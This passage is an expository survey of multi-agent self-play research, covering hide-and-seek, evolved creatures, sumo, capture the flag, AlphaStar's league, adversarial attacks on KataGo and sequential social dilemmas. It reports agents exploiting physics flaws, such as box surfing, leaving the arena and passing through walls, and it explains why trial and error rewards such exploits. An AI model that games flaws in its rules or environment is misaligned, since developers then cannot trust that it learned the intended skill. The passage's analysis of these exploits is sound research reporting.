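Here *r* is the reward on that step. A positive δ means the result was better than expected, and the algorithm makes the preceding actions more likely. To keep training stable, it stops pushing an action's probability further once the probability has moved about 20% from its value before the update.

During the preparation phase *r* is always 0, so δ depends only on the value estimates. Suppose a hider pushes a box into a doorway and its expected reward rises from 10 to 14. Then δ is 0.998 × 14 − 10, or about 4, and the hider becomes more likely to block doorways, although it has not yet received any reward. Later rewards contribute little directly, because the algorithm discounts each further step by about 5%, and a δ from 50 steps later has only about 7% of the weight of an immediate one. The hiders could therefore learn to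 build shelters long before the rewards began only if the value function gave a high estimate when a good shelter was in place.

### Six stages of strategy

Baker and colleagues ran the training three times. They identified the stages by watching games and by tracking how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

The agents first learned to chase and run away. These skills bring immediate reward, since a seeker that turns towards a hider may gain a point on the next step. Even clumsy attempts bring some reward, so the algorithm has plenty to learn from.

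After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. Running away had become less reliable as the seekers improved, and the whole team was penalized if even one hider was seen. A closed fort kept all the hiders out of sight for the rest of the game, and the seekers couldn't unlock the boxes. Teammates often brought separate boxes to the same place.

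The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to use ramps. They lost a point on every step while they were shut out of a fort, however well they chased. The ramps had been in the arena from the beginning, but a seeker gained nothing until it dragged one to the fort and climbed over, and random actions rarely produce that sequence.

Only about 10 million games later, the hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building their fort. They could already drag and lock boxes, so they probably needed few new skills to do this.

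After about 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to use a locked ramp to get into the fort. The researchers had expected the sequence to end before this stage. The seekers dragged a box to the ramp, climbed the ramp and stepped onto the box. They then rode the box across the floor to the fort and jumped in. The researchers called this "box surfing".

In the last stage, the hiders locked all the boxes as well as the ramps before building their shelter. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (November 2019) reports that this happened at 458 million games. Larger teams had an advantage because they could divide the work. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

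The hiders added to their earlier strategies rather than cycling through them the way players do in rock-paper-scissors. In the final stage they still locked the ramps and built forts, and they had also learned to lock the boxes. The rewards alone wouldn't have revealed this progress. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all.

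Baker and colleagues say each new strategy creates pressure on the other team to adapt, but they mean this only as an analogy to evolution. Baker told Quanta Magazine, "We aren't doing evolution in this environment," though he saw similar patterns.

### What the result cost and what it depended on

With the default settings, the agents reached the fourth stage after 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion simulated steps. This is more than the 110 million games that the rounded figures above add up to. Reaching that stage took 34 hours, and the network had only 1.6 million weights.

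The algorithm averages over a batch of experience before each change to the weights, and the size of that batch made a large difference. The default batch contained 64,000 excerpts of ten steps each. Halving it hardly changed the number of games required. With 16,000 or 8,000 excerpts, training did not reach the fourth stage. OpenAI's *emergent tool use*, a blog post about the experiment, adds that this was within the number of games allotted, so the smaller batches might have reached it eventually.

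Training also depended on information that the agents didn't have. The value function received information about the whole arena, including objects and agents behind walls. When the researchers restricted it to what each agent could see, training with the same computing budget never progressed beyond ramp use. This is probably because a hider in a closed room can't tell where the seekers are or whether they have a ramp, so a value function limited to the same information would estimate the fort's safety poorly. The agents didn't need the extra information after training, because the value function isn't used to choose actions.

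Baker and colleagues also varied how much the arena changed between games. They kept the batch size constant and counted the stages that appeared.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
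| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

The researchers conclude that random variation helps new strategies to emerge. The table supports a narrower claim, because the number of stages fell only when the researchers removed the walls. Fixing the team sizes and the boxes while keeping the walls made no difference. Removing the walls reduced variety and also made forts harder to build. A hider can close off a corner or a doorway with one or two boxes, but in an open room it has to build every side. In two of the arenas without walls, lone hiders never built forts and instead ran away, carrying boxes as shields.

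Training needed far more games when only the agent that set a lock could undo it than when its teammates could too. The minimum number of elongated boxes had a similarly large effect.

The finished policies still worked with four to six hiders or with three or four ramps, more than they had trained with. The hiders' reward declined gradually as the numbers rose.

### Comparison with curiosity

An agent can also learn without a specified task if it receives a reward for exploring. This is usually called intrinsic motivation. In the simplest version, which Baker and colleagues used as a comparison, the program counts how often the agent has been in each situation and pays a reward of

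0.1 / √*N*

where *N* is the number of visits so far. The first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01, so the agent does better by looking for something new.

The result depended on which details the program used to tell situations apart. When the program recorded only where the boxes were on the floor, the agent learned to move around the arena and push boxes to new places. When the program also recorded the boxes' rotation and velocity, the agent moved them much less, and there was even less movement when it recorded everything a hide-and-seek agent can observe. With the added details, a trivial change such as a slightly different angle counted as a new situation, so the agent could collect rewards without doing much. A more elaborate curiosity method, designed for complicated observations, did only slightly better.

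Agents rewarded for curiosity moved objects around with no apparent purpose, while the hiders in hide-and-seek built recognisable shelters. In hide-and-seek, a feature of the world matters if it helps one side win, so nobody has to decide in advance which features are important. The researchers therefore argue that competition will work better than curiosity as environments become more complex.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, it measured how far agents and boxes moved, which is only a rough indication of skill, since a locked fort is useful because it stays still. Second, the hide-and-seek agents had a different kind of human guidance, because someone had chosen a game in which boxes block the view and so are worth moving. When the researchers gave both kinds of agent five other tests, the hide-and-seek agents did better on three, but only slightly.

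### Food and the trapped seekers

Baker and colleagues tried several other games in the same kind of world. In one, the hiders could also earn rewards from food near the middle of the arena, but only while they were all out of sight. They learned to build their fort around the food, and the first four stages appeared as before.

In a harder version, each piece of food vanished when a hider came close, and another appeared elsewhere in a central square. The hiders needed a fort large enough to enclose the whole square. They learned to build one in about 15 billion steps when the square was one sixth as wide as the arena, and in 45 billion when it was one fifth as wide. When it was one quarter as wide, they had not learned to do this by the end of training, and instead ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

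In a third game, where visibility no longer mattered, three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers. The seekers earned 3 points for each piece they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. The hiders had the first 100 of the 200 steps to prepare. After about 70 billion steps of training, the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner during this time and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders did the pushing, while the third followed at a distance and fetched a box once the others had finished, so that it didn't block their way out. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible, but they never did.

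The strategy worked because others could still move the seekers while the rules kept them from moving themselves. It also appeared under slightly different rules. The original version penalized hiders for being near the outer wall after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, hiders took half as long to learn to trap the seekers, and one hider stayed inside the trap. When the penalty applied throughout the game, hiders learned to push the seekers from a distance with a long box, but learning this took twice as long.

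### How much of this was emergent?

Researchers call a behaviour emergent when nobody programmed it or rewarded it directly. Building forts and using ramps were emergent because the agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp. They had to discover that these objects were useful for hiding and finding.

The designers' choices limited what the agents could discover. They supplied ramps that an agent could drag and climb, boxes too tall to climb without a ramp, and a lock that opponents couldn't undo. A single action attached an agent to the nearest object, so it didn't have to learn to grip. The network received boxes and ramps as separate types of object, so it didn't have to learn to recognise a ramp either. The agents could find uses for these tools and combine them, but couldn't make new ones. The researchers had foreseen the first four stages, though they hadn't rewarded them.

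The researchers hadn't foreseen box surfing. OpenAI describes a series of strategies "some of which we did not know our environment supported". Surfing depended on a quirk of the simulation. An agent's movement action applied a force to its body whether or not it was on the floor, so an agent that held on to the box beneath it moved the box too. A person standing on a crate can't drag it across the room by pulling at it, because every pull comes with an equal push back through the feet. The most surprising strategy is therefore the one least likely to work outside the simulation. In a more accurate simulator, the sequence would probably have stopped at four stages, where the researchers had expected it to end.

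The agents exploited other flaws as well. Baker and colleagues report that some hiders left the arena behind a screen of boxes, and that agents used inaccuracies in the simulated physics. Trial and error reinforces exploiting a mistake in the rules just as it reinforces using the rules cleverly, since both earn the same reward. Agents may find such flaws before developers do, but developers have to remove them if they want agents to learn skills for the real world.

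Some specialists doubted that the experiment was much of an advance. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the AI company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods" in it after earlier successes in video games. Baker and his co-authors call it a proof of concept. They suggest that self-play in sufficiently complex environments could lead to open-ended growth, but acknowledge that the possible strategies in this environment are "inherently bounded" and will probably not go beyond the six stages. Once the hiders have locked every movable object, the seekers have nothing left to use. The experiment is good evidence that competition can produce a series of strategies that build on one another, but it gives little reason to think that such a series will continue indefinitely.

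### Replications and later versions

OpenAI released the code that builds the arenas, along with some trained policies, and later archived it. The company didn't release Rapid, the software that spread the training across many computers. In May 2024, a user on OpenAI's code page was still asking whether anyone could reproduce the training.

*SRL* (2023) presents a system for running reinforcement learning on thousands of processors and uses it to replicate OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. With the same arena, network and algorithm settings as the original, the agents went through the same four stages, up to locking the ramps. The other training systems the team tried couldn't handle the task. SRL reached the fourth stage up to three times as fast as OpenAI's published figure with a similar arrangement of computers, and up to five times as fast with a different one. The team could compare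 only with published figures, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much hardware it used. Yi Wu worked on both projects, so the replication wasn't entirely independent.

The same team doubled the area of the arena without making the games longer, so the hiders had to search more ground in the same preparation time. Training took almost twice as long to reach the fourth stage. Doubling the computing power halved the training time in one setup, which used more than 15,000 processor cores, but made little difference in the other.

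*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used a simpler arena from the original project, with one room in a corner, two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Its method starts most games partway through, in situations the agents can still learn from. It identifies these from the agents' value estimates. In a zero-sum game, the hiders' estimate should be the negative of the seeker's, so a mismatch means at least one is wrong. A recent change in the estimates also suggests that the agents are still learning. For example, while the hiders were learning to build forts, the method favoured starting positions with the hiders already inside the room.

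This produced all four stages with half as much experience as ordinary self-play. Training also reached the simple arena's known Nash equilibrium, which left the agents with no further tasks to set each other. Faster learning gets agents to this point sooner, but they would need a larger game to go further.

*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) describes a looser imitation, with flying agents that had no need of ramps. The hiders learned to block doors and windows after 2.3 million steps, which the paper compares with 25 million steps for OpenAI. The comparison is misleading, because OpenAI's figure was 25 million games of 240 steps each, or about 6 billion steps. Kamal and colleagues also rewarded the hiders for closing a door and trained them through four levels of increasing difficulty. With ordinary training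 and no levels, the hiders had learned only to run away after 3.3 million steps. Their success shows that direct instruction is quick, but not that competition alone can produce the same skill. These agents also found flaws in the physics, and some seekers passed through walls at high speed.

A richer world doesn't guarantee a longer sequence of strategies. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) placed four agents in a world modelled on Minecraft, with 22 achievements such as building a crafting table or making an iron pickaxe. Unlike in hide-and-seek, each agent earned a reward for making tools. The agents benefited from one another's work, and more than 90% of the time that an agent used a table, another agent had built it. But adding a reward for attacking other agents and a penalty for being attacked made the agents keep further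 apart and achieve less.

This is only weak evidence against competition as a source of skill. Training lasted 100 million steps, and OpenAI's agents needed about 300 times as many to reach the fourth stage. The agents in this experiment could also collect the reward for attacking without any new tool or technique, whereas OpenAI's seekers couldn't gain anything outside a fort until they found a way in.

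*AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, both run by a pretrained model. The players saw the arena through computer-generated images and acted by writing short programs. Their weights didn't change, but after each round of five games, each player reviewed its attempts and wrote notes for the next round. The hider built a shelter by the fourth round (at most 20 games), and the seeker used a ramp to cross a wall by the tenth (at most 50 games).

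The researchers caution that these figures don't give a ratio of learning efficiency, although their abstract presents them as a substantial gain. OpenAI's agents began with random weights and had to learn how to use ramps. The newer model started with knowledge of ramps and shelters, and its training data may have included accounts of the 2019 experiment, so its main task was to carry out a known strategy with an unfamiliar body. The results also come from a single recorded run. They show that a capable model can reach the same strategies within a few dozen games, but they don't show how much having an opponent contributed.

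## Self-play contests, from evolved creatures to StarCraft

Hide-and-seek belongs to a series of contests that goes back to the early 1990s. Researchers usually added something to plain self-play to fix a problem they had run into, such as beginners never winning a game or an agent learning to beat only its latest opponent. By 2019, programs trained with these additions could beat nearly everyone at some very difficult games. Later experiments with Go showed that a program of this kind can still lose to a much weaker player.

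### Creatures that fought over a cube

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks and had them compete for a cube. Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube and had eight seconds of simulated time to take control of it. If they finished at distances *d*₁ and *d*₂ from the cube, the first creature's score was

1 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁)/(*d*₁ + *d*₂)

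The two scores always added up to 2. If one creature ended 1 unit from the cube and the other 3 units away, they scored 1.5 and 0.5. A creature could therefore gain by pushing its opponent away from the cube as well as by getting close to it.

Sims used simulated evolution instead of reinforcement learning. Each creature's genes described its body and the circuits that moved its joints. In a typical population of 300, the best-scoring fifth survived, and their mutated or interbred offspring replaced the rest. The creatures had descendants, so "selection pressure" fits them better than it fits the training of a single network.

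If all 300 creatures had competed against one another, each generation would have needed 44,850 contests. Sims usually matched every creature against the previous generation's best, which took only about 300. In most runs this opponent came from a separate species evolving at the same time. The drawback was that the creatures' task could change abruptly when a champion with a different strategy took over.

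Some creatures learned to crawl, roll or walk to the cube. Others covered it with their bodies or pinned their opponents down. The overall winner knocked the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. In some runs the lead changed many times as each species countered the other's latest strategy. But competition didn't always start an arms race. In another run, one species succeeded early and its rival never found an effective counter.

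Most of the creatures also behaved the same way whatever their opponent did. One crab-like creature walked past the cube and over its rival. Only a few could follow the cube when it moved. Sims suggested that creatures might become more adaptable if they had to defeat many species instead of one or two.

### Backgammon, chess and Go

TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program, played only against itself. It learned to estimate its chance of winning from each position and corrected each estimate using the next one, much as the value function did in hide-and-seek. Backgammon probably suits this method because the dice create new positions even when a program always plays the same way.

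DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, combined self-play with a search through possible moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe how a later open-source Go program, KataGo, uses the same kind of training:

1. A neural network examines the board, assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates the chance of winning.
2. A search uses these figures to explore the most promising continuations, and the program chooses its move from the results.
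3. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimate comes closer to the final result.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network can learn to imitate stronger play even though its opponent is only a copy of itself. When the network improves, the search improves too, because it relies on the network's estimates.

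AlphaZero used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained a separate network for each game.

### Sumo wrestlers

A simulated wrestler with 17 powered joints can't stand up at the start of training, whereas a board-game program can make legal moves immediately. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained such bodies in four contests, including penalty kicks and sumo. In sumo, a wrestler won by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. The winner received 1,000 points and the loser −1,000. Both received −1,000 for a draw, so the game was not strictly zero-sum.

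Because an untrained body almost never wins by accident, the researchers began with an extra reward for basic skills such as staying upright. The reward at each step was

α × (basic reward) + (1 − α) × (contest reward)

Agents received the contest reward only on the last step of a match. The researchers gradually lowered α, the weight on the basic reward, to 0, usually over the first 10–15% of training. After that, the reward depended only on the result of the contest.

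To check whether this early help explained the skills that followed, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents that kept the basic reward throughout. These wrestlers learned only to stand and move towards the centre, and they lost clearly to wrestlers that had switched to the contest reward. The more interesting tactics therefore came mostly from competition. In one run, for example, a wrestler charged and its opponent stepped aside at the edge of the ring.

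The choice of opponents also mattered. When two agents trained only against each other's latest versions, one often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues drew opponents at random from different parts of the training history, then had the resulting sumo wrestlers compete with one another.

| Opponents came from | Average win rate, two-legged body | Average win rate, four-legged body |
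|---|---|---|
| The latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| The last fifth of training | 40% | 36% |
| The last half of training | 63% | 36% |
| All of training | 35% | 50% |

The latest version was the worst choice of opponent for both bodies. The researchers suspect that very old opponents were useless to the two-legged wrestlers because an untrained two-legged body falls over on its own. An untrained four-legged body stays upright and still gives its opponent some practice.

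After long training, the agents also specialized in beating their own training partners and did worse against agents from other runs. Training three policies together, each against current and past versions of all three, greatly improved the two-legged wrestlers but made little difference to the four-legged ones.

Bansal and colleagues also tested transfer by placing a wrestler alone in a simulated wind, which it had not encountered in training. At the weakest force, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for an agent that had learned to walk alone. At the strongest force, the averages were 123 and 95. The wrestler's training helped, but resisting a gust of wind is similar to resisting a shove, and the walker had practised neither.

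### Capture the flag

In sumo, each agent faces one opponent and has no teammates. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents in teams of two on a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena, in which each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. Tagging an opponent sends it back to base and makes it drop any flag it is carrying. Each training game used a new random map, and the agents saw only the pixels on their screens and the points they scored.

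A game lasted five minutes and required 4,500 actions from each player, so a single win or loss revealed little about which actions had helped. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, while those rewarded with the game's standard points did learn but levelled off below strong human players.

Jaderberg and colleagues had the training process set the rewards. They trained 30 agents at once, each with its own reward values for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Each agent used ordinary reinforcement learning to increase its total reward. From time to time, the training program compared two agents. If one seemed clearly weaker, the program replaced its network and reward values with copies of the stronger agent's, then occasionally changed the values at random by 20%. Values that helped agents win could spread through the population without a designer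 choosing them.

During training, the reward for picking up the flag started large and then shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when opponents captured a flag both doubled. Agents started following their teammates about midway through training and then mostly stopped. Defending the home base became common towards the end.

Each agent's teammates and opponents also came from the population. The program matched agents of similar skill, so the results were uncertain enough to learn from. Because teammates kept changing, an agent couldn't rely on the habits of any one of them.

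The agents learned to keep track of the game in ways nobody had specified. The researchers could usually tell from an agent's internal activity whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases. One artificial neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag.

In a tournament with 40 experienced players, on maps that were new to everyone, teams of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then they had a 5% chance of winning. The agents responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and hit 80% of their targets, compared with 48% for humans. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often than people did.

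Such a tournament measures how well the agents play against people who haven't played them before. Jaderberg and colleagues also asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses. With a different map for each game, the testers won only 25% of the time, even after twelve hours of practice. But on one fixed, complex map, they won consistently after six hours. They drew the routes the agents used most and coordinated their attacks to avoid them. The agents couldn't adapt because their weights no longer changed, a weakness that the random maps had hidden.

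### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, with most of the opponent's activity hidden. The best army against one opponent may be a poor choice against another, so a program that trains only against itself can easily cycle through the same strategies. DeepMind trained its program AlphaStar in a league of different players to prevent this.

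A preliminary version of AlphaStar learned by imitating human games instead of starting from random play (DeepMind, 2019). It won 95% of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at about the level of a human in the gold league. Reinforcement learning in the AlphaStar league came afterwards.

KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes three kinds of player in the league. Each player periodically added a frozen copy of itself to a shared store of past players.

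| Player | Trains against | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and all past players | Become strong against everyone |
| Main exploiter | The main agents | Find weaknesses in the current main agents |
| League exploiter | All past players | Find weaknesses that the league as a whole shares |

Suppose the main agent plays long games well but defends poorly in the first few minutes. A main exploiter can learn an early attack that beats it, even if that attack would fail against most other players. Once a frozen copy of the exploiter joins the store, the main agent has to learn a defence and remember it, because the copy remains a possible opponent. In plain self-play, the agent would face early attacks only if it made them itself.

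The exploiters therefore don't need to be good all-round players. Policy Space Response Oracles differs mainly in having no separate players trained only to find weaknesses. After adding a copy of itself to the store, an exploiter could also restart from the network that imitated humans. Restarting probably helped it find a different weakness instead of refining its attack on the last one, and it also means that some of the league's variety came from human players.

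*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races, which have different units and strategies. In a series of online games, it was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. DeepMind described it as the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game (*AlphaStar*, 2019).

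This is strong evidence that a league can control cycling in a complicated game. But the league could protect AlphaStar only against weaknesses that its exploiters discovered. The rating also came from games against many people, so it doesn't measure how well one frozen version would have done against a few strong players who had studied it for weeks, as the testers did with the capture-the-flag agents.

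### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

Wang and colleagues studied KataGo in this way, using another neural network to do the searching. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and with enough search it plays far better than any human.

The researchers froze KataGo and trained a second network, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but had no access to KataGo's weights. To give the adversary a chance of winning, the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as its results improved.

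The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, although its training used only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until the result was settled, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

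They trained a second adversary against this corrected version, and it found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then captured all of it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

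The second adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo with KataGo set to play much better than the best humans. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats human amateurs, yet the amateurs beat the adversary. This rock-paper-scissors cycle includes one of the strongest Go players ever built. Wang and colleagues point out that it goes against the spinning-top hypothesis, which predicts that such cycles become rare as skill increases. But a perfect Go player would never lose to an amateurish opponent, so KataGo may instead have been much further from perfect play than its results against humans suggested.

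Exploiting the weakness didn't require inspecting KataGo's network during play. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the same trap unaided. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program that the team didn't run. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly win. People have since used the method against several other leading programs. The adversary itself did less well against programs it hadn't trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

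A copy of AlphaZero had a problem similar to KataGo's. Wang and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which an adversary beat the copy in 90% of games when the copy played without search, and in 65% when it used a moderate amount.

### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began playing 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By the following May, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that used little search. But after more training against the repaired program, the adversary won 47% of games against it at a superhuman setting, using a slightly different form of the same attack.

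In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence. KataGo's developer had kept adding positions from newly discovered attacks to its training. A new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply. Another beat the December 2023 version with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and then couldn't legally recapture.

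They also tried to eliminate KataGo's remaining weaknesses through a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo trained until it could resist the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained to beat the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the final one still won 42% of games against it even when KataGo searched very deeply. A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games when KataGo used a shallower but still superhuman search. Training this separate adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo.

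Nearly all of these attacks used a ring. The adversaries varied its size, its position and the stones inside it, but Tseng and colleagues judge that these differences barely matter to a human defender. KataGo learned to handle each variation it met but didn't learn the general principle that a ring can be captured, which an amateur can pick up from a short explanation. The training did make attacks harder when KataGo searched deeply.

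This result also weakens the idea that a large enough store of past opponents makes a player safe. The defended KataGo had trained against a series of adversaries and could still beat them, but it failed against a variation that wasn't in the series.

In a third test, the team replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks, so the original type of network can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause.

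Their explanation is plausible, because a copy has the same blind spots as the original. If KataGo's network wrongly treats a surrounded ring as safe, it is unlikely to defend its own ring or attack its opponent's. The two copies then rarely reach a position that would reveal the mistake, so training can't correct it. By contrast, Wang and colleagues say, self-play tends to find and remove weaknesses that are easy to discover.

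Wang and colleagues suggest that training against populations of varied opponents, including leagues like AlphaStar's, may produce more robust players but require more computing power. The experiments with KataGo didn't test a full league.

### Mastery of one game and general capability

The word "general" can describe a training method or a trained agent. AlphaZero's method is general because it works for several board games, and DeepMind presented AlphaStar's methods as applicable, in principle, to other complex problems. A trained agent, however, is general only if it can cope with tasks it has not practised. A network trained for StarCraft can't play backgammon, and nothing in its league rewarded it for learning how.

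The contests so far provide limited evidence of this. The sumo wrestlers could stand in a wind, and the capture-the-flag agents could play on new maps with unfamiliar teammates, but in each case the body and most of the required skills stayed the same. KataGo's failures also show that an agent can master a game by every ordinary measure and still fail in some situations within it.

DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, varied the games themselves. A program generated three-dimensional worlds with different landscapes, objects and goals, such as holding a particular object or staying out of another player's sight. Players might have opposing or shared goals, and each received a description of its own. The training process chose games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. The last generation of agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million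 distinct tasks.

The researchers kept some games out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned at least some reward in nearly all the computer-generated test games, apart from a few that were impossible even for humans. That is much broader competence than a chess program has, but earning some reward is a lower standard than playing well, and the unseen games used the same physics and basic kinds of goal as the training games.

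XLand's successor, AdA (2023), tested whether an agent could learn a new task while playing it. Bauer and colleagues expanded the set of possible tasks to more than 10^40 and added hidden rules, such as two objects combining to make a third. The agent had several attempts at each task and had to discover the rules by experiment. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, but it could remember earlier attempts. On unfamiliar tasks, AdA improved over a few attempts about as quickly as human players.

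AdA is better evidence of general capability than a victory at any single game, but weaker evidence for autocurricula. Most of its new challenges came from a program that selected tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, rather than from competition between agents. The results suggest that wide variety in training helps agents adapt, whether or not it comes from rivals.

A more recent method goes further by letting a pretrained model choose the tasks. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) trains a team of agents on one StarCraft battle, then shows a recording to a model that can interpret video. The model also receives the team's win rate and a list of previous tasks, and recommends the next battle. The video is meant to reveal progress that a score misses. In one example, a team gained a clear advantage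 but then lost to a single remaining enemy. Its win rate was 0%, but the video model recommended more practice on the same battle, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

Pantè and colleagues tested the method on three battles that they had kept out of the curriculum. The table gives the final win rates.

| Training before the test | Ten marines against eleven | Three stalkers against four zealots | Three stalkers and five zealots on each side |
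|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Battles chosen at random | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Battles chosen from text alone | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Battles chosen from text and video | 53% | 84% | 76% |

Video made a large difference in the second and third battles and almost none in the first. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and random choices did fairly well in two of the three battles. Agents trained directly on each test battle, with settings chosen by an extensive search, did better than the video method on two of them. That search used about 100 times as much experience for each battle as the video method's entire curriculum.

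Despite the paper's title, this is not an autocurriculum in which learners set one another's challenges. The enemy troops followed the game's built-in program and didn't learn, so any new difficulty came from the video model's choice among existing battles. The agents also practiced each test battle for 10 million steps before the final measurement. The win rates therefore measure how well earlier training prepared them to learn another StarCraft battle, and the agents never played a different game.

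## Training agents that must both compete and cooperate

Animals that live in a group usually have reason to help each other, unlike two sumo wrestlers. A monkey competes with its companions for food and mates but also depends on them to notice predators. Game theorists call such situations mixed-motive, because the individuals' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe how lasting relationships could turn this mixture into an autocurriculum. When animals return favours, an individual can gain by cheating, which makes it useful to detect cheats and, in turn, to evade detection.

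Researchers reproduce mixed motives by giving each agent its own reward in a game that isn't zero-sum, so the agents can all gain or all lose. Many of these games are social dilemmas, like the one villagers face when they fish from a shared lake.

### Sequential social dilemmas

In the simplest social dilemmas, two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting, which means acting selfishly. Four payoffs describe the game:

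- *R* is what each player gets if both cooperate.
- *P* is what each gets if both defect.
- *S* is what a cooperator gets when the other player defects.
- *T* is what a defector gets when the other player cooperates.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma if *R* > *P*, *R* > *S*, 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and players are tempted to defect by greed (*T* > *R*), fear of exploitation (*P* > *S*), or both. The third condition means that players score higher by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. The Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs such as *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *S* = 0 and *T* = 4, involves both greed and fear.

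Real cooperation takes more than one choice, and a sequential social dilemma models this as a game of many steps in which agents must learn whole policies for cooperating or defecting. To test whether a game qualifies, researchers train policies under different conditions and classify them as cooperative or defecting by a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks. They then play the policies against one another and use the average total rewards as the payoffs *R*, *P*, *S* and *T*.

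Leibo and colleagues tried this with two games. In Gathering, two agents earn a point for each apple they collect. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so an agent benefits only by having the apples to itself. Agents learned to attack often when apples grew back slowly or removal lasted a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful.

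In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. A capture earns a larger reward when both wolves are close by. Some pairs learned to meet first and hunt together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

The researchers also varied the size of the agents' networks. Larger networks led to more attacks in Gathering but more cooperation in Wolfpack, so a more capable learner is not necessarily more cooperative. In each game, the extra capacity helped agents learn the more difficult behaviour. Aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

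### A shared orchard

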